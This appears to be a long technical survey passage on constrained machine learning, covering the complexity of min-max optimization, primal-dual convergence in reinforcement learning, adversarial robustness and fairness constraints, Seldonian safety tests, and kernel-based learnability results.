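*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies two players who choose points x and y. One wants to minimize f(x, y) and the other wants to maximize it, and linear constraints limit which pairs they can choose. An exact solution may not exist. For example, if f(x, y) = (x − y)² and both x and y are numbers between 0 and 1, the minimizing player wants to match the other, who wants to be as far away as possible, so no pair satisfies both.

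The paper therefore considers a local equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. If δ is below √(2ε/L), where L bounds how fast the gradient of f changes, such a point always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though finding it may take a very long time. In its model problem, one knows one end of a path in an enormous directged graph, can compute the neighbours of any node, and must find another end. If δ is as large as the whole region, an equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether it does is NP-hard.

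Daskalakis and colleagues also count how often an algorithm must evaluate f and its gradient. For local equilibria, the number of evaluations grows exponentially in at least one of 1/ε, the dimension and the two constants that limit how fast f and its gradient change. For a local minimum of a single function, a number proportional to L/ε is enough. The two cases differ because gradient descent with small steps keeps lowering a single function, so it cannot return to an earlier point. With two players, no quantity has to fall at every step, and the updates can cycle.

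These results may not apply to a Lagrangian. The proof by Daskalakis and colleagues uses constraints that couple the two players, so that the points open to one depend on the other's choice. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that such constraints can make the problem PPAD-hard even for a bilinear objective, if the players have different constraints. A Lagrangian has no such coupling, because the multipliers can take any non-negative values whatever the weights are.

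Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, prove that finding a local equilibrium is PPAD-hard even without coupling, when each player can choose any point in a cube independently of the other. They build a game in which every equilibrium gives the solution to one of two problems already known to be PPAD-hard. But their result does not cover the Lagrangian either, because the game's objective is non-concave for the maximizing player, whereas a Lagrangian is linear in the multipliers. Bernasconi and Castiglioni point out that many algorithms converge at polynomial rates when the objective is concave for the maximizing player.

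In adversarial training, a second player changes the input to cause mistakes. A network's loss is generally not concave in its input, so finding the worst change is difficult. A constraint on the loss under the worst possible attack adds this problem to the usual one of finding good weights.

For ordinary constraints, the main difficulty is finding the best weights at fixed multipliers. The polynomial-rate algorithms look for points where local changes bring little improvement, but the oracle has to come close to the global minimum. In the worst case, finding that minimum is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2025), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, also cite an earlier result that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time method can learn every one-hidden-layer network from samples if the inputs may have any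 distribution.

Results like these depend on unproved assumptions, and a prominent one failed in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) stated that solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time for some c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered, and OpenAI published a separate refutation. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new algorithms take 2^O(n log log n/√log n) time, which is less than exponential but still far more than polynomial.

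The results above rest on other assumptions:

| Result | Assumption | Effect of the ETH refutation | Does it cover a network's Lagrangian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a local min-max equilibrium is hard | PPAD has no general polynomial-time algorithm | none | no, because the Lagrangian is linear in λ |
| It takes exponentially many evaluations | none | none | no, for the same reason |
| Finding the best weights is hard | P ≠ NP | none | yes, in the worst case |
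| Learning a one-hidden-layer network is hard | cryptographic | none by itself | yes, in the worst case |

Results that did assume ETH may still be true. The blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) points out that a hypothesis can fail without its consequences being false. Brunner and colleagues show that slightly weaker versions of many of those consequences follow from an older hypothesis. For example, a result that ruled out all algorithms that take time 2^o(n) can be weakened to rule out those that take time 2^O(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0.

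If the assumptions behind the worst-case hardness results are true, no efficient algorithm can serve as the oracle for every dataset and network. Training may still succeed on chest scans or robot tasks, which may be much easier than the hardest examples. Any argument that it succeeds for a particular network has to rest on experiments or on special properties of the task.

### Convergence rates in reinforcement learning

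Paternain and colleagues bound the number of multiplier updates that an agent needs if it has an oracle. To get within an accuracy τ, beyond the oracle error ρ and an error ηB/2 from the step size, it needs at most

|λ₀ − λ*|² / (2ητ)

updates with one constraint, where λ₀ is the starting multiplier and λ* the optimal one. B is now the square of the largest possible violation, which grows with the planning horizon. If γ is 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the constrained reward must total at least 50, then B is 2,500. Keeping both τ and the step-size error at 1, on a scale that runs to 100, requires η = 0.0008. With λ₀ = 0 and λ* = 1, the bound is 625 updates, each of which requires the oracle to solve a full reinforcement learning problem.

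The oracle is unnecessary when a table can store a separate number for every state and action. In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) work with occupancy measures instead of action probabilities. This makes the problem linear, so it has no poor local optima. Their algorithm updates the occupancy measure and the multipliers in small random steps, using a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action.

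Bai and colleagues prove that about 1/ε² samples are enough to get within ε of the best reward without violating the constraints, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the problem's size. The earlier method with zero violation needed about 1/ε⁵. For ε = 0.01, and ignoring the same factors, the new method needs 10,000 samples instead of 10 billion. It avoids violations by training against limits that are tighter than the actual ones by a small amount κ.

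The algorithm averages the occupancy measures of its iterates and converts the result into one policy, so the agent does not have to draw a policy at random. This conversion is not available for neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their occupancy measures. A table with an entry for each state is also impossible when the states are camera images.

Policy-gradient methods replace the table with a policy π_θ that has fewer adjustable weights. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* identifies what is lost in the process. Natural policy gradient is a method that first estimates the advantage A(s, a), which is how much better action a is than the policy's average action in state s. The agent then looks for a direction w in weight space that reproduces the advantages as closely as possible, by minimizing

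E[(A(s, a) − w · ∇ log π_θ(a|s))²]

The compatible function approximation error is the smallest achievable error in reproducing the advantages. For a table of softmax probabilities it is zero, because setting w equal to the advantages reproduces them exactly. In that case, *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* proves convergence to the global optimum. With a smaller class, an error remains because the class may not contain the policies that the updates require.

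The robot that cannot tell two doors apart has this error even at its best feasible policy, which is to go on at each door with probability u = 0.5. At that policy, with λ = 1, going on is better than average at the second door and worse than average at the first, because of the penalty. The ideal update would raise the probability at the second door and lower it at the first, but the robot must use the same u at both. It reaches the first door twice as often as the second, so the two effects cancel exactly. The gradient is therefore zero, although the approximation error is 0.125.

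In this case the robot is already at the best feasible policy, u = 0.5, but it cannot stay there. The Lagrangian, which the robot is trying to maximize, is lowest at that policy, where it is 0.25, compared with 0.5 at both u = 0 and u = 1. If training adjusts u and λ together with α = 0.1, a small deviation eventually grows by about 10% per step. Adding a proportional term with K = 4 makes the deviation shrink by about 10% per step instead. The stabilized run can therefore find u = 0.5, which no oracle would return, since an oracle at λ = 1 picks u = 0 or u = 1.

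For large networks, the relevant error also depends on which states one averages over. The agent fits w to the states it visits now, but the gap in value between the optimal policy and the current one equals the average advantage of the optimal policy's actions over the states the optimal policy visits, divided by 1 − γ. A fit that is good on the agent's current states may be poor on the optimal policy's states. If the root-mean-square error on the latter is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, it can account for a loss of up to 0.01/0.01 = 1 unit of value. More iterations or samples don't remove this error, which researchers often call the transfer error or bias.

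A larger network may reduce the bias, since it has more directions w to reproduce the advantages. Measuring the bias directly would require knowing which states the optimal policy visits, so the guarantee again depends on a constant that nobody can compute for the network they want to deploy. It is still easier to inspect than the plain oracle assumption, because it concerns a regression at each step rather than the distance to a global maximum. An engineer can at least measure the regression's fit on the states the agent visits, or on states from a better policy if one is available.

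### A robustness experiment on images

Chamon and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, using ResNet18, a standard convolutional network. After ordinary training, the network classified 85.4% of the test images correctly. Changes designed to mislead the network, each altering a pixel by at most 1% of its range, reduced accuracy to below 15%.

Adversarial training, which trains on such altered images, raised accuracy under attack by up to a factor of four after 300 passes over the data (epochs), but lowered accuracy on clean images. The constrained version instead minimizes the loss on clean images while keeping the loss on altered images at or below a limit of 0.1 or 0.4. Chamon and colleagues chose these limits by trial and error. They updated the multiplier once per epoch, so the run used the shortcut that their theorems do not cover.

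The constrained network was much more robust than the ordinary one and more accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained one. Training it could take two to five times as many epochs as adversarial training, depending on how hard the constraint was to meet. Training used a weak attack with five small steps, while the test used 50 steps and kept the worst result of ten attempts, so the robustness did not depend on testing with the same weak attack.

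In the run with a limit of 0.1, the multiplier λ rose above 200 in the first phase of training and ended between 0 and 0.5. At λ = 200, a change of 0.01 in the loss on altered images changes the Lagrangian by 2, which is close to the loss of about 2.3 from guessing at random among ten classes. Early training therefore optimized almost entirely for robustness, but by the end the altered images had little influence.

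Chamon and colleagues then took the constrained network and continued training it on clean images only. It lost some robustness but remained more robust than a network trained on clean images from random weights. They conclude that the ordinary loss has fairly robust minima, but that gradient descent may not easily reach them from a random start.

This result shows a limitation of the oracle assumption. When the multiplier λ is close to zero, the Lagrangian nearly equals the loss on clean images, and both a robust and a fragile network can nearly minimize it. An oracle could return either with a small ρ. The constrained run probably found the robust one because a high λ earlier in training had already moved the weights towards it. Starting from random weights with λ fixed near zero would amount to ordinary training, which produced the network with less than 15% accuracy under attack.

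## Does a constraint met on training data hold on new data?

Suppose the hospital's network errs on 7% of the minority group's training scans. The promised limit of 8% applies to future patients, so the hospital needs to know how far the training error rate can be from the true one. The estimation error ζ bounds that difference.

If someone fixes a network before collecting the data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far its error rate on N independent scans can be from its true error rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)), which is 0.6 percentage points for 50,000 scans and δ = 0.05. The inequality does not cover a trained network's error rate on its training scans, because training picks the network for doing well on those scans.

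### Bounding every network at once

Uniform convergence solves this by bounding the difference for every network in the class at the same time, including whichever one training picks. Chamon and colleagues give two forms of ζ, one based on the VC dimension d and one on the Rademacher complexity R_N:

ζ = B √( [1 + ln(4(2N)^d/δ)] / N )

ζ = 2B·R_N + B √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

B is again the largest possible loss. For error rates, d is the largest number of examples on which the class can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. R_N measures how well the class can fit noise. Each example gets a random sign, +1 or −1, which multiplies its loss, and R_N is the expected value of the highest average that any network in the class can then reach.

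For a network with a VC dimension of a million and 50,000 training examples, the first formula gives ζ ≈ 15. This bound is vacuous because two error rates can never differ by more than 1. ζ falls below 1 only with more than 17 million examples, and reaches 0.1 at about 2.2 billion. The second formula is also vacuous if the network can memorize any labelling of its training data. In that case, some network in the class is wrong exactly where the sign is +1 and right everywhere else, so R_N equals 1/2 and ζ is greater than 1.

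A network may still do well on new data when its bound is vacuous, but the bound cannot guarantee it. Newer bounds are tighter because they consider what a particular training algorithm does, not everything the class can express. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the expected difference between a model's disparity on new data and on training data. The bound grows with the amount of information that the trained model carries about its training examples. For demographic parity, it also contains the factor 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups. This factor is 6.5 times as large for groups of 9,600 and 400 as for two groups of 5,000.

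In experiments with neural networks on COMPAS and on Adult, a dataset of US incomes, the bounds followed the actual differences closely. But they take a lot of computation, because each point in the experiments took 1,050 runs. They also limit only the average difference over many possible training sets. The calculation uses examples that the network did not train on, and a hospital with such examples could test its network on them directly.

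### When the sample rules out the best model

Imposing the limits directly on sample averages can be a mistake even for a class of two models, where uniform convergence is no problem. Chamon and colleagues show this with a class that contains only the models A = (1, 1) and B = (1, 0), each a pair of weights (θ₁, θ₂).

The loss is the average absolute value of θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. The input (x₁, x₂) is (τ, −τ) half the time, with τ uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, and (0, α) otherwise, with α uniform between 0 and 1/4. For model A, with θ₁ = θ₂ = 1, the two τ terms cancel and the loss is half the mean of α, or 1/16. For model B, with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, the loss is half the mean absolute value of τ, or 1/8. The true constraints are θ₁ ≥ 1 and θ₂ ≤ 1. Both models satisfy them, so A, which has the lower loss, is the best choice.

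On a sample, the constraints become

θ₁ ≥ 1 + τ̄θ₂ and θ₂ ≤ 1 + τ̄θ₁

where τ̄ is the sample average of τ. Model A meets the first only if τ̄ ≤ 0 and the second only if τ̄ ≥ 0. It therefore passes only if τ̄ is exactly zero, which has probability zero. B always passes. However large the sample, the learner almost surely ends up with B and twice the necessary loss, although with 10,000 examples A's violation is typically only about 0.002.

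The example is deliberately fragile, because A meets both limits with no margin and the class contains no model between A and B. If the class also contained (1.01, 0.99), that model would meet both limits on any reasonably large sample, with a loss of about 0.064. The two constraints also use the same draws of τ. If each had a separate sample, A would meet both limits one time in four.

The dual formulation can avoid the problem because a small violation adds only a small amount to the Lagrangian instead of disqualifying the model. If the multipliers add up to Λ, the sample Lagrangian is within (1 + Λ)ζ of the true one for every model, so their minima differ by at most that amount. This produces the ζ term in the bound for finite networks. In the example, A's sample Lagrangian is 1/16 + (λ₁ − λ₂)τ̄. With τ̄ = 0.002 and multipliers that add up to at most 10, it cannot exceed 0.0825, and the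 dual value approaches the correct 1/16 as the sample grows.

However, this requires a cap on the multipliers. Without one, and with τ̄ still 0.002, dual ascent would raise λ₁ to about 31, where A and B have the same Lagrangian value and the dual value is also 1/8. Slater's condition normally provides the cap, but neither A nor B satisfies the first constraint with slack, so the theorem of Chamon and colleagues doesn't cover their own example.

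Another option is to loosen the sample limits by slightly more than the expected sampling error, which would let A pass. Chamon and colleagues point out that this can also admit models that break the true limits, and that a tight estimate of how much to loosen the limits is rarely available.

### How much data does one constraint need?

Each constraint depends only on the examples it concerns. Equalized odds divides the data especially finely, by both group and true label. Researchers often test it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 162,770 training images, of which only 1,387 show blond men. The error bound in *FIFA* has a separate term for each such subgroup, proportional to one over the square root of the subgroup's size. That factor is almost 11 times as large for blond men as for the whole training set. In the paper's experiment on CelebA, the gap between training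 and test data was more than ten times as large for the equalized odds violation as for the classification error.

Checking a limit on a rare event takes even more data. Suppose the hospital also wants to limit one dangerous mistake, such as clearing a patient who needs surgery that day, to 1% of minority patients. The table shows how many minority patients it would need in its sample to be 95% confident that the limit is met.

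| Method | Result it must see | Minority patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial test of a fixed network | no mistakes | 299 |
| Exact binomial test of a fixed network | at most 12 mistakes | 2,000 |
| Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed network | a rate of 0.5% | 60,000 |
| VC bound with d = 1 million | a rate of 0.5% on the training data | 1.1 trillion |

The first figure, 299, is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 5%. That test needs few patients, but a network that makes the mistake in only 0.5% of cases would pass it just 22% of the time. With 2,000 patients, the same network would pass 79% of the time. The group makes up 4% of all patients, so finding 2,000 of them means collecting data on about 50,000 people. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more patients because it ignores how little the average of a rare event varies.

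### What happens with large networks?

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, trained a large image network to detect five conditions in about 223,000 chest X-rays. They added penalties meant to equalize its performance for men and women. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random image with the condition above a random one without it. The table gives the average gap in AUC between men and women.

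| Penalty | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Disparate impact | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that penalties can make a network less fair on new data. But the test set had only 234 images, so its gaps are very uncertain and are weak evidence that the penalties did harm. On the roughly 45,000 validation images, which these networks did not train on, no penalty changed the gap by more than 0.004, which is good evidence that the penalties had little effect.

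The face recognition experiment is more worrying. A stricter training criterion for women's faces cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points on new photographs of people in the training set. On photographs of 1,000 people outside the training set, it widened the gap from 4.2 to 8.1 points. Even the penalty that seemed to work on the X-rays increased the differences between age groups, which no penalty covered, while it narrowed the difference between the sexes in detecting one lung condition.

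Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, explain why fairness penalties stop working in large networks. A network that classifies every training example correctly has an error rate of zero in every group, so it looks perfectly fair on that data and the penalty has nothing left to correct. They tested MinDiff, a penalty in Google's TensorFlow software, on networks of different widths trained to recognize blond hair in CelebA photos. They measured the difference between the percentages of blond men and blond women that each network missed. MinDiff reduced this difference from 49 to 37 points in a narrow network, but only from 42.5 to 41.6 in the widest, a change well within the margin of error. An oversized network reached zero training loss after about 20,000 of its 48,000 training steps, and the penalty had no effect from then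 on.

Dual ascent has the same weakness. If the hospital's network memorizes the 400 minority scans, its measured error on that group is 0%. The 8% limit then appears satisfied, so the multiplier falls to zero and the rest of the run is ordinary unconstrained training. Demographic parity is an exception. If the groups have different rates of positive labels, a network that predicts every label correctly still violates the constraint, and the violation remains visible during training.

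One remedy is to keep the network from memorizing its training data. Veldanda and colleagues adjusted the decision threshold for each group to keep the difference in the rate of missed cases within 10 percentage points, then compared overall error rates. With MinDiff alone, the widest network had an error rate of 6.1%. Stopping training early lowered this to 4.7%, as did flooding, which reverses the gradient step whenever the training loss falls below a set level. On a second dataset, of birds, flooding helped only slightly, so the best choice depends on the data.

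In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) let the penalty change only the last layer of the network. They first train the whole network without the penalty, then freeze the other layers and retrain the last one with it, using 1,569 CelebA images from each combination of sex and hair colour. The last layer has only about a thousand weights, compared with 11 million in the full network. When they trained the full network with the penalty, error rates for men and women differed by 0 points on training data but by up to 50 on test data. When they retrained only the last layer, the gaps were 3 and 11 points. Accuracy fell from 91.4% to 89.2%.

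*FIFA* instead makes the network classify examples from small subgroups by a wider margin. With a fairness tolerance of 1%, ordinary training violated equalized odds by 6.7% on the training data and 20.3% on the test data. With the wider margins, the violations were 5.3% and 2.8%. The 2.8% is probably optimistic, because the paper reports the settings that did best on the test data. CelebA's test set also has only 180 blond men, so a measured miss rate of 20% among them is uncertain by about 6 points either way. Neither method guarantees that the deployed network will meet a given limit.

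Later work has made progress but has not settled the question. On the COMPAS dataset, Laakom and colleagues found that the difference between training and test disparity was twice as large under some fairness methods as under ordinary training. Drawing half of every training batch from each sex helped some methods much more than others. With 2,500 training examples, it reduced test disparity from 0.098 to 0.008 for one method but only from 0.136 to 0.126 for another. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues built a benchmark from US Census data and noted that the field still had no widely accepted method for training deep networks under constraints.

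### Choosing the multipliers on separate data

In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) train the weights on one dataset and choose the multipliers on another. If a network has memorized the training data, its constraint violations still appear on the second dataset, so the multipliers stay high.

The benefit comes from using the second dataset to set only the multipliers. There is one multiplier per constraint, while a network may have millions of weights. In one of their algorithms, the multipliers can take only a finite set of values, and the training data alone determine the network for each value. The second dataset therefore has to be accurate only for those networks. With 400 validation examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 6.8 points for one fixed network and 10.2 points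 for 100 networks at once, regardless of the networks' size.

Cherepanova and colleagues also tried held-out data, but all three penalties left a larger gap on the X-ray test set than no penalty. They applied the penalty directly to the held-out images, so millions of weights could adapt to those images, and they suspect that the network overfitted them too. In Cotter and colleagues' method, by contrast, the held-out data affect the weights only through the multipliers.

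That restriction also limits the method, because the multipliers still act on a penalty measured on the training data. If the network has memorized those data and the penalty is already zero, raising the penalty's weight changes nothing, so the method probably also needs early stopping or something similar. The bound on violations no longer includes the complexity of the function class, but it assumes that the generalization error on the training data is small, which a VC bound cannot establish for a large network. Constraints did hold better on new data in the experiments, but these used simplified algorithms that have no guarantee.

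One can also enforce a limit after deployment. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) adds a final layer that adjusts predictions for a batch of people at once. An online primal-dual algorithm lets single batches violate the limit but guarantees the limit holds in aggregate over time. This method suits limits on the predictions themselves, such as equal average scores. The hospital could not use the method for the 8% limit, because it doesn't know which predictions are wrong until the true diagnoses arrive.

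### A safety test that can refuse

Seldonian algorithms take a more cautious approach, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017). A typical one works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Train a candidate model on the first part, by any method.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's violation.
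4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The algorithm returns an unsafe model only if the model's true violation is higher than its upper confidence bound, which happens with probability at most δ. This argument does not depend on strong duality, approximation error or the quality of training, so it holds for any network. The drawback is that the algorithm may never return a model.

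The choice of confidence bound matters a great deal when data are scarce. Suppose the hospital keeps 200 of its 400 minority scans for the test and sets δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality then adds a margin of 8.7 points to the measured error rate, so even a classifier that made no errors would fail the 8% limit. A bound based on Student's t-test, which assumes that the average is normally distributed, accepts up to 10 errors. But a classifier with a true error rate of exactly 8% would make 10 errors or fewer 6.9% of the time, more than the promised 5%. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* calls algorithms with such approximate guarantees quasi-Seldonian and recommends them as a compromise because strict ones tend to need too much data.

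For a simple error rate, the hospital can use an exact binomial test, which the classifier passes if it makes at most 9 errors. A classifier with a true error rate of 5% would pass only about 45% of the time, so a failed test may just mean that there was too little data.

The 5% is the chance that the whole procedure returns an unsafe model. The chance that a model is unsafe given that it has passed can be much higher. Suppose 95% of the hospital's candidates have an error rate just above 8% and the rest have one of 5%. About 3.7% of the unsafe candidates and 45% of the safe ones would pass, so roughly 60% of the models that passed would be unsafe. The guarantee also weakens if the hospital keeps adjusting a rejected model and testing it on the same 200 scans, because it is then choosing the model partly by its test result, which the split was meant to prevent.

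*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares these high-probability guarantees with bounds on the expected violation, which are less conservative but allow occasional violations. The paper also points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solutions but cannot regulate a model that someone else's algorithm has already trained.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a cost model is trained on these comparisons to score how harmful an answer is. Training then maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average cost, plus a safety margin, below a limit. The algorithm returns the language model only if it passes a t-test on held-out prompts.

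In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. Zero failures in 30 independent trials would put the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, so the result only just supports the promised 10%. Every candidate passed the final test, so the trials never showed it rejecting an unsafe model. A second experiment, with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared the algorithm with Safe RLHF, which constrains the average cost but has no final test. Both methods met the three loosest of five limits, but only the new algorithm met the two strictest. Each comparison was run once.

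The certificate concerns the average score from the cost model. If the cost model scores a harmful answer as harmless, the test counts it as harmless too. The average can also meet the limit despite rare but serious failures. For example, if 99 answers score −1 and one scores +90, the average is −0.09, which meets a limit of zero. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that prompts after deployment come from the same distribution as those before it, and they warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

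## Can a class be rich enough for the theorem and still learnable from data?

Strong duality and generalization place conflicting demands on a function class. The proof of strong duality needs a decomposable class, meaning one closed under splicing, but such a class can usually fit any labelling of a finite sample, so good performance on the sample is weak evidence of good performance on new data. Networks of one fixed size can generalize but are not closed under splicing, which is why the guarantee of Chamon and colleagues has an error term in ν that no amount of data removes.

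*Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) avoids this term by stating the problem over a rich class and learning from data with a smaller class that grows with the sample size.

### A kernel class that grows with the sample

A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), is a smooth bump centred on x′. Its function class consists of weighted sums of such bumps, f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ k(x, xⱼ), and limits of these sums. Each function has a norm. For a finite sum, the squared norm is Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). Functions that change sharply have large norms.

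This class is not decomposable, because its functions are continuous and splicing two of them can create a jump. But it is dense in a decomposable class, the space L_p of all functions whose p-th power has a finite average. Kernel functions can therefore approximate any function in L_p as closely as desired, on average. If the losses are bounded and change at a limited rate with the output, the Lagrangian has the same lowest value over both classes for any multipliers. If the inputs are also non-atomic and Slater's condition holds, the larger class has no duality gap by the Lyapunov argument, so the kernel class has none either.

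The whole kernel class is still too rich to learn from a sample, so the learner considers only functions with a norm of at most Q. For a Gaussian kernel, the Rademacher complexity of this restricted class is at most Q/√N, where N is the number of examples. The learner lets Q grow with N, but more slowly than √N, for instance as N^(1/4). With 10,000 examples, Q is then 10 and the complexity is at most 0.1. With 100 million, Q is 100 and the complexity is at most 0.01. Each function in the full class is eventually included, and the sampling error still shrinks to zero.

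Rahimi and colleagues prove that the optimal value of the sample dual problem then converges, with no fixed residual, to the true optimum P*, the best value any function in L_p can achieve. Boero and colleagues had also removed the residual, but relative to the best feasible network of a fixed size.

But convergence may be very slow. The paper gives an explicit sample size under a source condition, which limits how large a norm the learner needs to get close to the Lagrangian's lowest value. In favourable cases, the number of examples grows like 1/ε⁴, where ε is the allowed error in the optimal value, so halving ε requires 16 times as many examples. The formula requires at least 110 trillion examples when ε is 0.1, the Slater margin is 0.05, and losses are at most 1 and change no faster than the output.

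### The closure-realization gap

As before, a correct optimal value does not guarantee a safe model. Suppose the earlier model A (loss 0, risk 1) outputs 1 for every input, model B (loss 1, risk 0) outputs 0 for every input, and the limit on risk is still 0.5. For any other output, loss and risk add up to more than 1. At the optimal multiplier, λ = 1, the Lagrangian's minimizers in L_p are A, B and all their splices. These include A, which exceeds the limit, and the half-and-half splice, which has a risk of exactly 0.5.

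A kernel function on the cube is continuous, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1. If the kernel class includes constants, its only minimizers are A and B, whose risks differ from the limit by +0.5 and −0.5. Steep kernel functions come arbitrarily close to the splice, so the optimal value is still correct, but none of them is a minimizer.

Rahimi and colleagues measure this failure with the closure-realization gap. The slope of the dual function at a multiplier equals the constraint violation of the model that minimizes the Lagrangian there. Where several minimizers tie, the dual function can have a kink with a whole range of slopes, which correspond to averages of the minimizers' violations. The gap at an optimal multiplier is

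ε* = sup over slopes s of [ inf over minimizers f of maxᵢ |vᵢ(f) − sᵢ| ]

where vᵢ(f) is the amount by which f violates constraint i (negative if f meets it with room to spare). In words, one finds the kernel minimizer that best matches each slope, and the gap is the worst mismatch. In the example, the slopes at λ = 1 run from −0.5 to 0.5 and the two minimizers match only the ends. The worst-matched slope is 0, so the gap is 0.5.

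The gap is zero if the dual function has no kink at the optimal multiplier, because all minimizers then have the same violations. There is no kink whenever almost every input has a single best output at that multiplier. In L_p the gap is always zero, because for each slope at a kink there is a splice whose violations match it. Rahimi and colleagues call the gap a property of the problem rather than of a modelling choice, but their problem includes the choice of a class without splices.

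With enough data, their learner exceeds each limit by at most ε* plus an arbitrarily small amount. Its loss exceeds P* by at most about (4B/ξ)ε*, where B is the largest possible loss and ξ is the Slater margin. The kernel class is therefore fully PACC learnable if ε* is zero. In the example with A and B, the bound on violations guarantees nothing because it allows a violation of 0.5, the largest possible.

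The feasibility result also assumes that the minimizers found on the sample approach those of the true Lagrangian. The paper's general test for this assumption works only where each input has a single best output, in which case the gap is zero. For a positive gap, Rahimi and colleagues checked the assumption by hand in one example, with inputs between 0 and 1 and a gap of 1/4. The learner in that example can violate the limit by the full 1/4. They expect that a faster-growing Q would reduce the violation, because the functions could become steep enough to approximate a splice, but they do not work out how fast Q must grow.

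These theorems cover kernels and an idealized learner, not trained networks. The learner finds the exact optimal multipliers for the sample, then exactly minimizes a Lagrangian that is generally not convex. If several minimizers tie, it must also pick one whose constraint violations match a suitable slope. The bounds have no term for the optimization error ρ.

### Why no sample size works for every distribution

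For each problem, the theorem guarantees that some sample size is enough, but that size depends on the unknown data distributions. One reason is that a smaller Slater margin requires more data. Rahimi and colleagues argue that earlier PACC results depend on the distribution in the same way, even where the definitions in those results suggest that a single sample size works for all problems.

They also prove that no universal sample size exists for these kernel classes, even without constraints. Suppose the space of possible scans is divided into a million equally likely regions, and a coin toss for each region decides whether everyone in it has the disease. A sample of 1,000 scans reaches at most 1,000 regions, so the learner can only guess in the others and will be wrong in about half of them. Yet some kernel function gets almost every region right, so 1,000 scans are not always enough.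 The same construction rules out any other fixed sample size if there are enough regions.

The guarantee therefore does little to help decide when to stop collecting data. To calculate the required sample size, a hospital would need to know the distribution of its data, which is what it is collecting the sample to learn.

### What samples can reveal

The duality part of the kernel argument relies on density, and networks of growing size are also dense in L_p. Networks can also be very compact, but the theorem of Grohs and Voigtlaender largely rules out learning them from correspondingly few examples in the worst case.

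The theorem covers all functions on the cube [0,1]^d that ReLU networks with n nonzero weights can match to within n^(−α) at every input, for every n. A learner receives the function's exact values at N points. It may choose the points in advance, use randomness and compute for as long as it likes. If the networks have at most L layers, with L at least 3, and weights of bounded size, the best guaranteed error at the worst input falls like N^(−β), where

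β = (1/d) · α/(α + ⌊L/2⌋)

and ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down. For d = 10, α = 2 and L = 4, β is 0.05. Halving the error then takes about a million times as many samples, although the network itself needs only 1.4 times as many weights. If the depth is unlimited, β is zero, so no power of N describes the improvement.

Grohs and colleagues extended this in 2025 to L^p norms, which average the p-th power of the error over the inputs and then take the p-th root. The average error is p = 1, root-mean-square error is p = 2, and the error at the worst input is the limit p = ∞. For each p, the best rate is at most

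β ≤ 1/p + (1/d) · α/(α + ⌊L/2⌋)

The idea of the proof is to hide a bump between the samples:

1. Draw a box of half-width r = N^(−1/d)/4 around each of the N sample points. Together, the boxes cover at most N(2r)^d = 2^(−d) of the cube, which is at most half. A random point therefore has at least an even chance of lying outside all of them.
2. Centre a bump g of half-width r on such a point. It is zero at every sample, so the learner sees only zeros and must give the same answer for g as for −g.
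3. No answer can be close to both. For at least one of the two functions, the error is at least the size of g.
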